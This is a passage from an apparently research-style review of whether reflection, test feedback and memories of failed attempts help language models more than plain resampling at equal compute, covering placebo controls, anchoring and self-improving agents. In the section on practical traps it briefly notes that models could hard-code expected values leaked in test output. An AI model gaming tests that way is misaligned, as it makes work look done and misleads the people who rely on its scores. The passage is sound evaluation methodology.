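In Mirzaei's version of Reflexion, the model had to label each of its answers correct or incorrect, and it reflected and retried only after labeling an answer incorrect. The 1.5B model labeled its answers to all 300 questions correct, so it never retried. Its scores were 3.9 and 1.7 points above the voting curve, among the best results for that model, because it had generated little more than one answer per question. The 3B model retried on 23 percent of GSM8K questions and 69 percent of MATH-500 questions.

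Since the 1.5B model never retried, its Reflexion scores should have matched those for a single temperature-zero answer. Reflexion scored 74.0 percent on GSM8K, against 72.0 for the single answer, and 46.0 percent on MATH-500, against 47.3. Evidently, scores can differ by a point or two even between procedures that should be equivalent.

The forced version skips the verdict and always reflects and retries three times. It did worse than repeated sampling in all six comparisons, so reflecting on every answer was a worse use of tokens for these models and prompts. But the model doesn't choose when to retry, so the results cannot show whether Reflexion would help a model that chose well. The prompt also warns that the answer may be wrong even when it is right, so the results give little evidence about whether the model can detect its errors.

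When retries are optional, researchers should therefore report how often the model retried, separately for right and wrong first answers. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether the model reflected successfully or never reflected at all.

### Evidence in favour of refinement

Several studies have found that refinement beats plain sampling, but most of them matched something other than tokens.

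| Study | Refinement | Plain sampling | What they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 16 answers, each corrected once | 32 answers | Complete solutions |
| Wan and colleagues | One answer, then 3 or 5 rounds of two calls | 3 or 5 answers | Rounds with samples |
| Bilal and colleagues | 8 answers, each with 4 rounds of three calls | 8 answers | Initial answers |

The strongest case for reflection comes from training models to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for right answers on each of two attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Before training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself lowered its score on competition mathematics from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. After training, its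 score rose from 60.0 percent on the first attempt to 64.4 percent on the second, without any feedback on whether the first answer was right.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the trained model a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers, each corrected once, raised it by 10.5. SCoRe has no separate critique and each correction is a full solution, so the two methods use roughly the same compute if corrections are about as long as first attempts. A stricter baseline would be a vote over answers from a model trained only to answer once, which scored 61.8 percent on its first attempt.

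The changes in individual answers also suggest that reflection does more than provide extra samples. Before training, the model changed about 30 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10 percent of its wrong answers. After training, those rates were about 2 percent and about 15 percent. If training had only made the model reluctant to change its answers, it would have corrected fewer wrong ones.

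*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which models write a structured description of the task, listing its variables, constraints and problem type, before trying again. On Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, one round raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 38.8 to 87.8 percent. The method also generally matched or beat voting, but five rounds take 11 calls, counting the first answer, while voting used only five. Extra calls do not explain all of the improvement, because a version that wrote a plain summary instead of the structured description did much worse with a similar number of calls.

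Even so, the description is about the task, not the model's mistake. Having the model write the description before any attempt would show whether the first answer contributes anything. A variant for weaker models is even further from self-monitoring, because it gives them a description that GPT-4o-mini wrote before a successful correction. The weaker models therefore get help from both another model and the answer key.

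In Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), *Refining Over Resampling*, the gap in compute is much larger. Their method writes eight answers, then rewrites, criticises and corrects each one four times, which takes 104 calls, compared with eight for the vote. They acknowledge not giving voting the same compute. If a vote over eight answers uses eight times as much compute as one answer, then by their figures refinement used between 6 and 34 times as much compute as voting, depending on the model.

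Their largest gain was on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 percent with voting and 58.0 with refinement. Without the critique step, it still scored 55.6, so most of the gain came from rewriting. A poor starting point may explain much of the rest. In Mirzaei's experiment, an instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 58.0 percent on 150 of these problems just by voting over eight answers.

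*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat parallel voting in GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, and claims to have matched compute between the two. It also replaces the ordinary vote with one that gives more weight to low-entropy answers, where the model concentrated its probability on few options. The result is evidence for refinement itself only if the parallel answers get the same weighted vote.

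Results vary on tasks where a computer can run the answer, such as coding. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave seven models the error messages from their failed code and found that whether repair beat resampling depended on the model.

### Larger and newer models

None of these studies ran the comparison on the leading commercial models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from open reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three such models, with 8, 20 and 30 billion parameters, on 150 recent contest questions. They examined what should be allowed to overturn a majority vote over 16 answers, which scored 78.4 percent on average.

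Eight more answers were sampled, and the vote among the original 16 was replaced only if at least five of the new answers agreed on a different one. This changed the vote in 1 percent of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Choosing better among the original answers could also help only to a limited extent, because none of the 16 was correct in 57 percent of the cases where the vote was wrong. Self-checking raised accuracy by just 0.1 points under a strict rule that let the model replace the vote only after it had consistently rejected that answer and accepted another.

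Running programs that the models wrote raised accuracy by 1.7 to 2.6 points. In a separate test with the 20-billion-parameter model, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output changed no votes at the same threshold. The useful information apparently came from running the programs, though these changes involved only five questions.

Ma and Zhang did not equalise total compute, but their results show how the compute budget affects the comparison. Once the voting curve is flat, doubling the number of plain answers adds almost nothing, so a reflective method can win with a very small gain. At a small budget, where the curve is still steep, the same gain would be less than the gain from extra plain answers. A study should therefore show the curve at several budgets.

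Reasoning models also rarely change their answers when asked to reconsider. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode changed 2.2 to 6.1 percent of its answers, compared with 42 to 90 percent for ordinary models of similar size. It scored 73.6 percent after self-correction, the same as a vote over its first answers. Reasoning models may already check and revise their work before answering. If so, the plain samples contain reflection too, and the comparison measures only what a further request to reflect adds.

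### What a loss or a win can establish

If reflection loses to repeated sampling at equal cost, it is an inefficient way to raise the score, but the model may still have information about its errors. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its answers were right. On competition mathematics, it rejected 46.1 percent of its wrong answers and 8.9 percent of its right ones, a gap of 37 points on the measure Cacioli used. On GSM8K, the figures were 15.6 and 0.8 percent. GPT-4's verdicts therefore contained some information about its errors, perhaps from surface cues, yet Reflexion did worse than voting when GPT-4 judged its own answers.

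The same verdicts helped more when Wang and colleagues used them to weight the votes. The weighted vote beat the ordinary one on the two mathematics tests just mentioned but did worse on three other datasets. A model's ability to detect its errors is separate from how much a particular method gains from it, so an experiment on monitoring should score the verdicts as well as the final answers.

A win for reflection is ambiguous too, because the reflective prompt may have varied the attempts or supplied useful instructions. Placebo feedback can help test for these effects. The baseline may also have been weak. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting hurt two small models on 57 and 66 percent of the problems in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Where voting lowers the overall score, a reflective method can beat it at equal cost without doing better than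 one sampled answer, so the method should have to beat both.

Wang and colleagues also found a method whose advantage did depend on judgement. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several partial solutions, rates them and continues from the best. With GPT-4, this beat voting by a wide margin on Game of 24, even at equal cost, and accuracy fell steeply when random choices replaced the ratings. But when GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's partial solutions, the method still solved 72 percent of the puzzles, compared with 76 percent when GPT-4 rated its own. A weaker model with access only to the text could therefore provide most of the ratings' benefit.

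## Separate the feedback from the sight of the failed attempt

A model that retries with feedback usually receives both its failed attempt and a message about what went wrong. These can have opposite effects on the retry. Separating these effects requires placebo feedback, a message with the form and position of real feedback but none of its diagnostic content.

### Four ways to ask again

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran this comparison on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python programming tasks. Each model first wrote one program per task at temperature zero. If that program failed its tests, the model had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, under one of four conditions:

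- **Blind resampling:** the original task again
- **Placebo:** the task, the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect
- **Feedback:** the task, the failed program and the real test output, which gave a failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned
- **Reflection:** the same as feedback, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program

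Comparing blind resampling with placebo measures the effect of showing the model its failed program with a bare notice of failure. Comparing placebo with feedback measures the effect of adding diagnostic content. Only the comparison between feedback and reflection bears directly on self-monitoring, because the test output comes from an external checker. The checker also decides when to retry and when to stop in all four conditions, so this gives none of them an advantage.

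The table shows the share of tasks that three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved after all retries.

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6 percent of the tasks at its first attempt. Feedback seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it scored 6.1 points below blind resampling (p = 0.006). At 7B the conditions did not differ significantly, and reflection solved three more tasks than blind resampling. Real feedback scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points above the placebo at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. None of these three differences is statistically significant, though the 3B difference is ten tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible there. Blind resampling generated the fewest tokens at every size, while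 reflection generated 5.5 times as many at 1.5B and 2.5 times as many at 7B.

Verma ran these models with compressed weights, which might have made them worse at using a long prompt. With uncompressed weights, the 1.5B model still scored 6.3 points lower with feedback than with blind resampling. The result also held in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo condition scored lower than blind resampling by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B. Real feedback again had no detectable advantage over the placebo.

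Across these six configurations, the placebo's deficit shrinks as first-attempt accuracy rises (r = 0.96). Verma's explanation is that committing to a first attempt does more harm when the attempt is worse. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a stronger model has fewer failures to retry, which limits how large the deficit can be. The deficit is 14 to 18 percent of the tasks each model first failed in the four weaker configurations, and 11 and 7 percent in the two strongest. It therefore still declines by this measure, but the evidence for the decline comes from only two models.

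### Anchoring

Verma attributes the deficit to anchoring, the tendency to reproduce an earlier attempt with small edits when that attempt is visible. Verma measured how similar the text of consecutive programs was, on a scale where 1 means identical. Showing the failed program raised average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33 and 68 percent of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt (similarity above 0.95), compared with 2 to 14 percent under blind resampling.

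Anchoring is the opposite of strategy diversification. Suppose each fresh program has an independent 10 percent chance of solving a task. At least one of eight fresh programs would then solve it 57 percent of the time. If four of the eight copy the failed program instead, the chance falls to 34 percent. Anchoring can therefore hide a real benefit of feedback when feedback is compared with blind resampling. The placebo is a fairer baseline for the content of the feedback, because both conditions show the failed program.

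Text similarity is a rough measure. Renaming every variable lowers it without changing the method, while a one-character edit can fix a bug and leave the similarity near 1. Comparing what the two programs return for the same inputs would help tell these cases apart.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured anchoring directly from the model's probabilities. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a particular action before any attempt, *p*₁ its probability once the prompt contains that action and an error message, and *p*ₙ its probability if a neutral acknowledgement replaces the error message. Then

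log *p*₁ − log *p*₀ = (log *p*ₙ − log *p*₀) + (log *p*₁ − log *p*ₙ).

The first bracket is the effect of having the action in view, and the second is the effect of marking it as a failure. Useful feedback should make the total effect negative, but it was positive in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The actions were tool calls, which are commands to outside software such as a calendar. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and seeing the call accounted for 83 percent of the total effect on the log scale. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76 percent of the effect, but telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not reduce it.

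Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so a model can anchor on an attempt it did not make. A longer prompt alone does not seem to cause the harm, since accuracy did not detectably change when Verma added two solved examples from other tasks. But those examples were correct programs and came before the first attempt. A closer control would show a failed program from another task during retries.

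### The notice, the program and the test results

Verma's placebo adds the failed program and the failure notice together. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated them in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment used 290 model-task pairs in which all eight of the model's earlier samples had failed. Every condition allowed four new attempts.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
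|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and real test results | 26 |
| Real test results | 15 |
| Failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program | 8 |

Every prompt that showed the failed program also included a notice that it had failed and a request for a different solution. Adding only the notice and the request to the task had no detectable effect, so most of the harm probably came from the program itself or from the extra length.

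İşcan found that real test results beat a placebo with the same layout, contrary to Verma's finding. Of the cases solved under only one of these two conditions, 22 were solved with the real results and 7 with the placebo. İşcan's harder tasks may explain the difference from Verma, and so may the feedback, which listed up to six failed tests. The placebo did better in a separate sample of 60 cases, so the question remains open.

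Adding the failed program and the notice to the test results raised the number of solved cases from 15 to 26, perhaps because test results are hard to use without the program that produced them. An experiment that never shows the test results alone would miss this increase.

Feedback needs to beat both a placebo and blind resampling, in which the model sees nothing. With only the placebo for comparison, İşcan's test results would have appeared to help. But the models solved just as many cases with blind resampling, even though İşcan had selected tasks on which repeated sampling had already failed.

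### Reflection may help by adding variety

In Verma's experiment, reflection reduced anchoring on the failed program. Compared with feedback alone, it lowered the similarity between attempts by 0.04 to 0.12 and cut near-identical retries by roughly a third. It was also the most accurate of the three conditions that showed the failed program, beating feedback alone by 0.8 points at 3B and 1.8 at 7B. Those gains could come from more varied attempts rather than from a correct diagnosis, and they are small enough to be chance. At 1.5B, similarity fell by 0.11 but accuracy did not change.

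Three additional conditions would help separate variety from diagnosis:

- a request for a different approach, with no diagnosis
- a diagnosis of similar length taken from another task's failure
- ordinary feedback at a higher temperature, chosen so that attempts differ as much as they do after reflection

If reflection still solved more tasks when similarity and token use were equal, the content of the diagnosis would be the likely cause. Asking the model to diagnose another model's failed program would then show whether it is any better at diagnosing its own.

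### Feedback that did help

Feedback can be useful without being about the failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, a lookup table supplied a short instruction, such as to grasp an object before lifting it, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Within five retries, the model recovered from 85.3 percent of 252 initial failures, compared with 68.3 percent with blind resampling.

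Instructions for a different kind of failure on the same task worked just as well, at 86.1 percent, and so did one fixed instruction per task. The benefit apparently came from knowledge about the task, which the model could have used before it failed. When Aphale and Singh included the fixed guidance in the initial prompt, first-attempt success rose from 19.3 to 36.9 percent, although the prompt's general wording also differed from that of the ordinary prompt. On a task that required a different grip, the standard guidance hurt recovery, which was 82.5 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for blind resampling.

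Aphale and Singh also showed the model the old program along with the same guidance and asked for an edit. Recovery fell to 21.4 percent, though the request to edit may have caused some of that drop. In an earlier run, written reflections scored lower than blind resampling (56.0 versus 70.6 percent), even though the model that wrote the new program saw only the reflections, not the old code.

The best evidence that a model can use the specific content of feedback comes from a training experiment. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama 3.1 models on programming contest problems. The models saw test output after each failed attempt and earned a reward if their final program passed all the tests, including hidden ones. Given three attempts per problem, the trained 70B model solved 40.1 percent of the problems when it saw feedback between attempts and 30.3 percent when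 the attempts were independent. Before training, it solved 27.4 percent with feedback and 26.2 percent with independent attempts.

Gehring and colleagues then replaced the test output with output from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. Successful repairs fell sharply, so the trained models had been using the content of the test output. But the chance that at least one of ten solutions was correct fell only slightly, which suggests that the models could still find answers by trying varied programs. The unrelated output may have misled the models, so a neutral placebo would help show how much of the drop came from losing useful information. Training also led the models to make larger edits, whereas the untrained models often returned the same code.

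### Larger models

Evidence on larger models is less direct, because the studies lack one or more of Verma's conditions. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems by resampling than by repairing its code from error messages (79.9 against 76.8 percent). Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3 against 90.9 percent), and Qwen3 32B did equally well with both. But repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, and the study had no placebo, so the differences could come from the temperature or from seeing the failed code.

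Anchoring does occur in larger reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models an incorrect solution, usually written by another model, and told them to check it before solving the problem. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2 to 90.4. These two models showed no loss on some other contests. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, fell from 51.9 to 18.8 percent.

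Cheng and colleagues also measured anchoring in the structure of the reasoning. They represented each Game of 24 solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and measured the difference between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after an incorrect draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were. Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect.

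The researchers then looked only at runs in which the model had itself identified the draft as wrong. In these runs, models from the OpenReasoning-Nemotron family recovered most or all of their lost accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. A model can therefore detect an error and still be influenced by it, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is a failure of control rather than of monitoring.

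Test output may also add little because it rarely reveals the fault. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fix 200 real software bugs, with and without the ability to run the project's code. Preventing the agents from running code lowered their success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.25 points. In 81 to 100 percent of their failures, the agents' own tests had passed before the official tests failed. The agents could still read and revise their edits in both conditions, so the experiment measures the benefit of test output but not the harm from anchoring.

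### What news of an error gives away

Telling a model only that its answer was wrong can appear to improve its accuracy. In an early study, *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let them retry the ones they missed. They compared eight kinds of help: a notice that the first answer was wrong, keywords describing the error, general advice, an explanation, instructions, a worked solution, all of these combined, and the combination with the correct answers left in. Every kind of help raised every model's accuracy. GPT-4 rose from 78.6 percent to 82.7 with the bare notice, 83.2 with keywords and 92.5 with a worked solution.

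Because the models retried only wrong answers, no score could fall. Being told an answer was wrong also showed the model which answers to change and let it rule out one option each time. Renze and Guven suggest that models may simply have switched to their second choice. With only this notice, models corrected between 11 and 29 percent of their errors. Guessing at random among the remaining options would correct 33 percent on four-option questions and 25 percent on five-option ones, so the gain doesn't require better reasoning.

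The richer kinds of help revealed much more about the correct answer, because the models wrote them after seeing it. Renze and Guven removed the answer's letter and text, but the reasoning often remained. In the example solution in their own prompt, the last step multiplies 4 by 4, so the deleted "16" is easy to recover. The higher scores for explanations and worked solutions are therefore weak evidence that models learned from their mistakes.

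### Practical traps

Temperature zero can make blind resampling look useless because the model may repeat its failed attempt. Verma found that retries at temperature zero returned exactly the same program. Renze and Guven used temperature zero throughout and had no blind condition. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call and starting again at temperature zero produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving the call in view.

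All conditions should therefore use the same temperature above zero, and the comparison should preferably be repeated at other temperatures above zero. Aphale and Singh's guidance helped in most tests at temperature 0.7, but at 0.2 it did 19.6 points worse than blind resampling on one version of the lifting task.

Token limits can also favour one condition, as they did in Mirzaei's experiment. Reflection answers are especially likely to be truncated because they put prose before the program. In an early version of the experiment, Verma found that a limit had affected one condition but not another, and corrected it before the final runs. Researchers should report the number of truncated answers in each condition.

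Test output can leak answers as well. If it includes expected values, a model can hard-code them instead of solving the problem. Verma's feedback used inputs from the same tests that determined the score, although any leak would have favoured the conditions that scored lower. İşcan and Gehring et al. reduced this risk by also requiring programs to pass tests that the models never saw.

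## Test whether a memory of failed strategies does more than vary the next attempt

Some agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) keep a lasting record of what they have tried and read it before trying again, often with an instruction to avoid what failed. *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example. One copy of a model solves a problem, a second checks the solution, and a third accepts it, patches it or orders a restart. The program then stores lessons from problems that went well on the first attempt and from problems that used up every retry. With GPT-4o-mini, this method scored 85.1 percent on MATH-500, compared with 78.9 percent for majority voting. That gain combines the effects of retries within each problem and memory carried between problems.

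When an improvement does come from the memory, the agent may have learned why an approach failed and chosen a better one, or the list of failures may only have led it to try something different. The second explanation is strategy diversification. In the earlier two-strategy calculation, blind switching produced most of the benefit that a perfect diagnosis would have.

### MetaShare

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, studied agents that improve themselves by rewriting the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model. Each round works as follows:

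1. A program picks an existing agent, and three copies of a model each propose a change to its code.
2. Automatic checks discard changes that do not apply or compile, and the program picks one of the rest at random.
3. A benchmark scores the changed agent. In a separate call, the same model that proposes changes describes this one in a sentence or two, and the program stores the description with the rise or fall in score.
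4. Before the next round, the program shows the proposers up to five of the most successful changes. A separate section, labelled as approaches to avoid, holds up to five of the least successful.
5. Every ten rounds, an auditor reads the stored changes and lists kinds of change that are missing or rare. The auditor is a model that does not know the task. The proposers are told that they must attempt something on its list.

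The table shows median results from five runs on Polyglot, a set of 225 coding tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45% | 44–46 |
| Failure descriptions shuffled | 38% | 37–39 |
| No auditor | 30% | 30–31 |
| No memory, same number of proposals | 28% | 28–30 |

Shuffling the failures lowered performance by 7 points, so something in their content mattered. But the shuffled version, which still had the list of successes and the auditor's demands, kept 10 points of the full system's 17-point advantage over the system with no memory. Without the auditor, memory added only 2 points.

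### What the shuffle left intact

A shuffled control should break the link between each item and its outcome, but this one broke only part of it. Each failure record kept its score but received another failure's description, so every description in the section on changes to avoid still belonged to a change that had not raised the score. The agent could no longer tell how badly each change had failed, and it no longer saw the five worst. In one run that Bhutani and colleagues trace in detail, the first 19 changes all left the score at zero, so shuffling those records would have made almost no difference.

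The 7 points therefore probably underestimate the value of knowing what failed. They are also little evidence of the value of learning why it failed, because the stored descriptions don't explain failures. The model that writes them has instructions to state what a change does and why it might help. A stricter control would present untried changes as failures, or would list real failures from an unrelated benchmark.

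The result is harder to interpret because the agents, prompted by the auditor, also learned to replace o3-mini, the model that solved the tasks, with GPT-4o-mini. Bhutani and colleagues attribute 11 of the 15 points gained with the auditor to this replacement and 4 to better search. With o3-mini throughout, the full system scored 34 percent, only 6 points above the version with no memory. The shuffled version scored 38 percent, so some of its runs probably changed models too. If they did so less often or later than the full system, that alone could account for the 7-point gap between them. Repeating the shuffle with the model fixed would settle this.

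The traced run also shows how an agent can repeat a failure despite having a memory. In rounds 10 to 19, seven separate lines of agents added some form of majority voting ten times in a row, and none of these changes helped. A sample prompt from later in the run lists five failures to avoid, all from the first six rounds, and voting is not among them. When many records tie at zero, "the five worst" can leave out the mistake that agents keep making. An experimenter should therefore save what the agent saw as well as what the memory contained.

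The auditor then listed eight missing kinds of change, and all three proposals in the next round came from its list. One of them, a program for choosing between models, raised the score on a 60-task development set from 0 to 50 percent. The auditor had no information about what the tasks were, so it is unlikely to have worked out why voting failed on them. It flagged the changes as too similar and called for more variety.

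None of this required an agent to assess itself, because the benchmark evaluated every change. The model that proposed the changes also wrote the descriptions, but in separate calls where it was not asked whether a change had worked. The proposers only had to use the benchmark's results and the auditor's list.

### What a record adds to a plain retry

Other experiments compare retries with and without a record of the failed attempt. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, had two OpenAI models fix real bugs in Python projects. After each failure, they started several new attempts from the original code and varied what the agent saw. Some attempts included a "lesson", which was the model's own written account of the cause of the failure and the next steps.

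| What the retry saw | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the failure | 28% | 48% |
| Notice that it had failed | 31% | 41% |
| Notice and lesson | 37% | 47% |
| Notice and transcript | 43% | 58% |

The smaller model did 12 points better with the transcript than with the notice alone, the only statistically significant difference in success. So a transcript can help more than a notice that the attempt failed. The lesson, where any self-diagnosis should appear, helped no more than the transcript it summarised.

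The transcript seems to have helped mostly by stopping the agent from finishing without editing any code, which fits neither reading neatly. In the main run with GPT-5.4-mini, 31 percent of plain retries ended without an edit, compared with 14 percent of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited a file the real fix had changed, success rates were almost the same, at 44 and 46 percent. Ye and colleagues found this pattern after seeing the data, and it may partly reflect their limit of eight steps per attempt.

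A much larger gain appears in robot control. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with a simulated robot arm in which the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason. For example, one lock opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. On tasks where the scene was reset after each failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86 percent of the time if it kept its history and 62 percent if a fresh copy made each retry. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 79 and 58 percent. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts, so extra attempts do not explain the gap.

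But the history included images and measurements of the same scene, with the same hidden obstacle. An agent could learn about the obstacle from these whether or not it knew anything about its own reasoning. Memory may help less where there is less to learn about the surroundings. *VRL-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on websites and simple computer tasks, reports that none of three ways of storing written lessons did better than memory-free retries in every setting.

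### Ask for a different approach

An experiment on memory could include a retry in which the agent gets no log, only an instruction to use a different approach. If the agent does as well with this instruction as with its log, using the same amount of compute, the contents of the log have added nothing. A similar request, given with a notice of failure, had no detectable effect on İşcan's small coding models, but that experiment did not compare it with a stored record of strategies.

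An agent that can't see the log has no record of which approaches to avoid. A second version should therefore list the approaches already tried, without giving results or reasons. Comparing this version with the bare instruction measures how much it helps to know what to avoid. The rest of the record's value can then be measured by comparing this version with the full log.

Existing systems mix these ingredients. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), a separate agent turned each failed attempt at a scientific programming task into a structured record. Plain retries solved 31.6 percent of the tasks, and retries with one record solved 36.8 percent. These percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, which would make the gain two tasks. Each record also recommended an alternative, so an agent could have gained by following the advice without using any information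 about the failure.

Xie and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol a set of rules that included changing at least one decisive choice on every retry. Success within three attempts rose from 75 to 90 percent. The rules also told the agent to test surfaces before committing, recheck finished steps and write notes, so the separate effect of requiring a change is unknown.

### Swap in another run's log

A yoked control replaces the agent's history with that of another run. The design comes from animal learning experiments in which one dog could end a series of shocks, while the shocks to its yoked partner depended on what the first dog did. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies this design to two copies of a language model in training. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) replaces the latest message an agent receives from itself with one it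 sent at the same step of another episode, which keeps the frequency of each message the same.

Applying the design to a log of failed strategies is also a proposal. The experimenter runs one model twice on each task, keeps the pairs in which both runs fail, and lets each run continue with either its own log or the other run's. The two logs should have the same format and labels and be similar in length.

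The swap is informative only if the agent carries something besides the log over from its first run, such as the conversation, half-finished code or changes to its own program. If every retry starts afresh with only a log, the agent has no closer connection to one log than to the other. Both come from the same model working on the same task, so they should help equally on average.

Even if the agent does carry something over and does better with its own log than with its partner's, this would not show that it understood its failure, because its own log also rules out the approach it was most likely to repeat. Suppose an agent has just failed with approach A and, because its earlier work is still in view, would next choose A with a probability of 60 percent, B with 20 percent and C with 20 percent. Only C works. If its own log rules out A and the other probabilities are rescaled, it chooses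 C half the time. If its partner's log rules out B instead, it chooses C a quarter of the time. The agent succeeds twice as often with its own log as with its partner's, without any insight into why A failed.

Matching the logs by approach, so that the partner also failed with A, would address this. An advantage that remains after matching is harder to explain by elimination. Another arm could rule out A without giving any history.

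A real log of failed attempts doesn't always stop a model from repeating them. Gumaan found that small models at temperature zero repeated a failed tool call word for word on 19 percent of items once the failure was in view, compared with none beforehand. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a Qwen model switched strategy in every case when it had no history, in 87 percent after a neutral history and in 23.5 percent after a history of dead ends. A record of failure can therefore reduce variety, much as anchoring does. In the same experiment, telling some agents that the earlier work was someone else's had no detectable effect on switching in any model.

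### Mix wrong approaches with slips

A more direct way to separate the two readings is to test whether the agent changes its approach selectively. Some attempts fail because the agent used the wrong approach, and others because it used the right approach but made a slip, such as misspelling a file name. An agent that monitors its work should change its approach only after the first kind of failure, while one that merely diversifies will change it after both.

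The test needs to include blind resampling, because it can look selective too. Suppose the model chooses the right approach on a set of tasks 70 percent of the time and the wrong one 30 percent. A fresh attempt will then change approach 70 percent of the time after a failure with the wrong approach, but only 30 percent of the time after a slip in carrying out the right one. The table compares this pattern with three idealised agents.

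| Agent | Switches after a wrong approach | Switches after a slip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Blind resampling | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Pure diversifier | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Strongly anchored agent | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

An agent in this experiment would have to exceed 40 points before its selectivity counted as evidence of monitoring.

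This test is also a proposal, but parts of it exist. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) start from a command-line task that an agent has solved and find an assumption behind the solution, such as being able to write to a certain folder. They then change the system so that the assumption no longer holds, and keep the new task only if the old solution fails and an adapted one works. On one set of 140 pairs of original and changed tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84 percent on the originals to 53 percent on the changed versions. Models that adapted poorly repeated failed approaches more often. These tasks could supply the wrong approaches for the test. To supply the slips, an experimenter could plant a small error in a working solution and check that correcting it is enough to solve the task.

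The two kinds of failure must also look alike. If every wrong approach ends in "permission denied" and every slip in "file not found", an agent can pass by reading the error message. Because the experimenter creates the planted failures, success with them shows only that the agent can diagnose attempts in general. Comparing its performance on planted failures and on matched failures from its own runs would show whether it has any advantage in diagnosing its own.

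Scoring requires a definition of a switch in strategy. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) offers a usable rule, under which a judge looks at the underlying strategy and ignores small changes to a command's arguments or target. The judge should not know which kind of failure came before.

The LEAF experiments come closest to this test, since Xie and colleagues distinguish slips from failures they call traps, where the approach has to change. In 51 percent of the attempts where the GPT and Opus models missed the cause of a trap, they treated it as a slip and adjusted speed, force or distance. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in 24 summaries that agents wrote of failed puzzle attempts. All 24 blamed execution or observation. Fifteen proposed resuming the failed plan, and none proposed a different one.

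So these agents switched too little, the opposite of what a pure diversifier would do. But every LEAF task contains a trap, so an agent that always changed its approach would look good there. Wang's records could help fill this gap because they include a label for each failure, implementation or method, and a recommendation to retry or try a new method. An experimenter who planted the failures could check those labels against the true causes.

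### Learned, fixed and random switching

If an agent decides for itself when to switch, its decisions should beat simple rules that need no judgement. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, derive when one such rule pays off, though they do not test it on models. A solver makes up to two attempts and, after a failure, switches to another strategy at random with probability ρ. Compared with keeping the same strategy, this changes the chance of success by

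ρ × Σ πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)(θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ).

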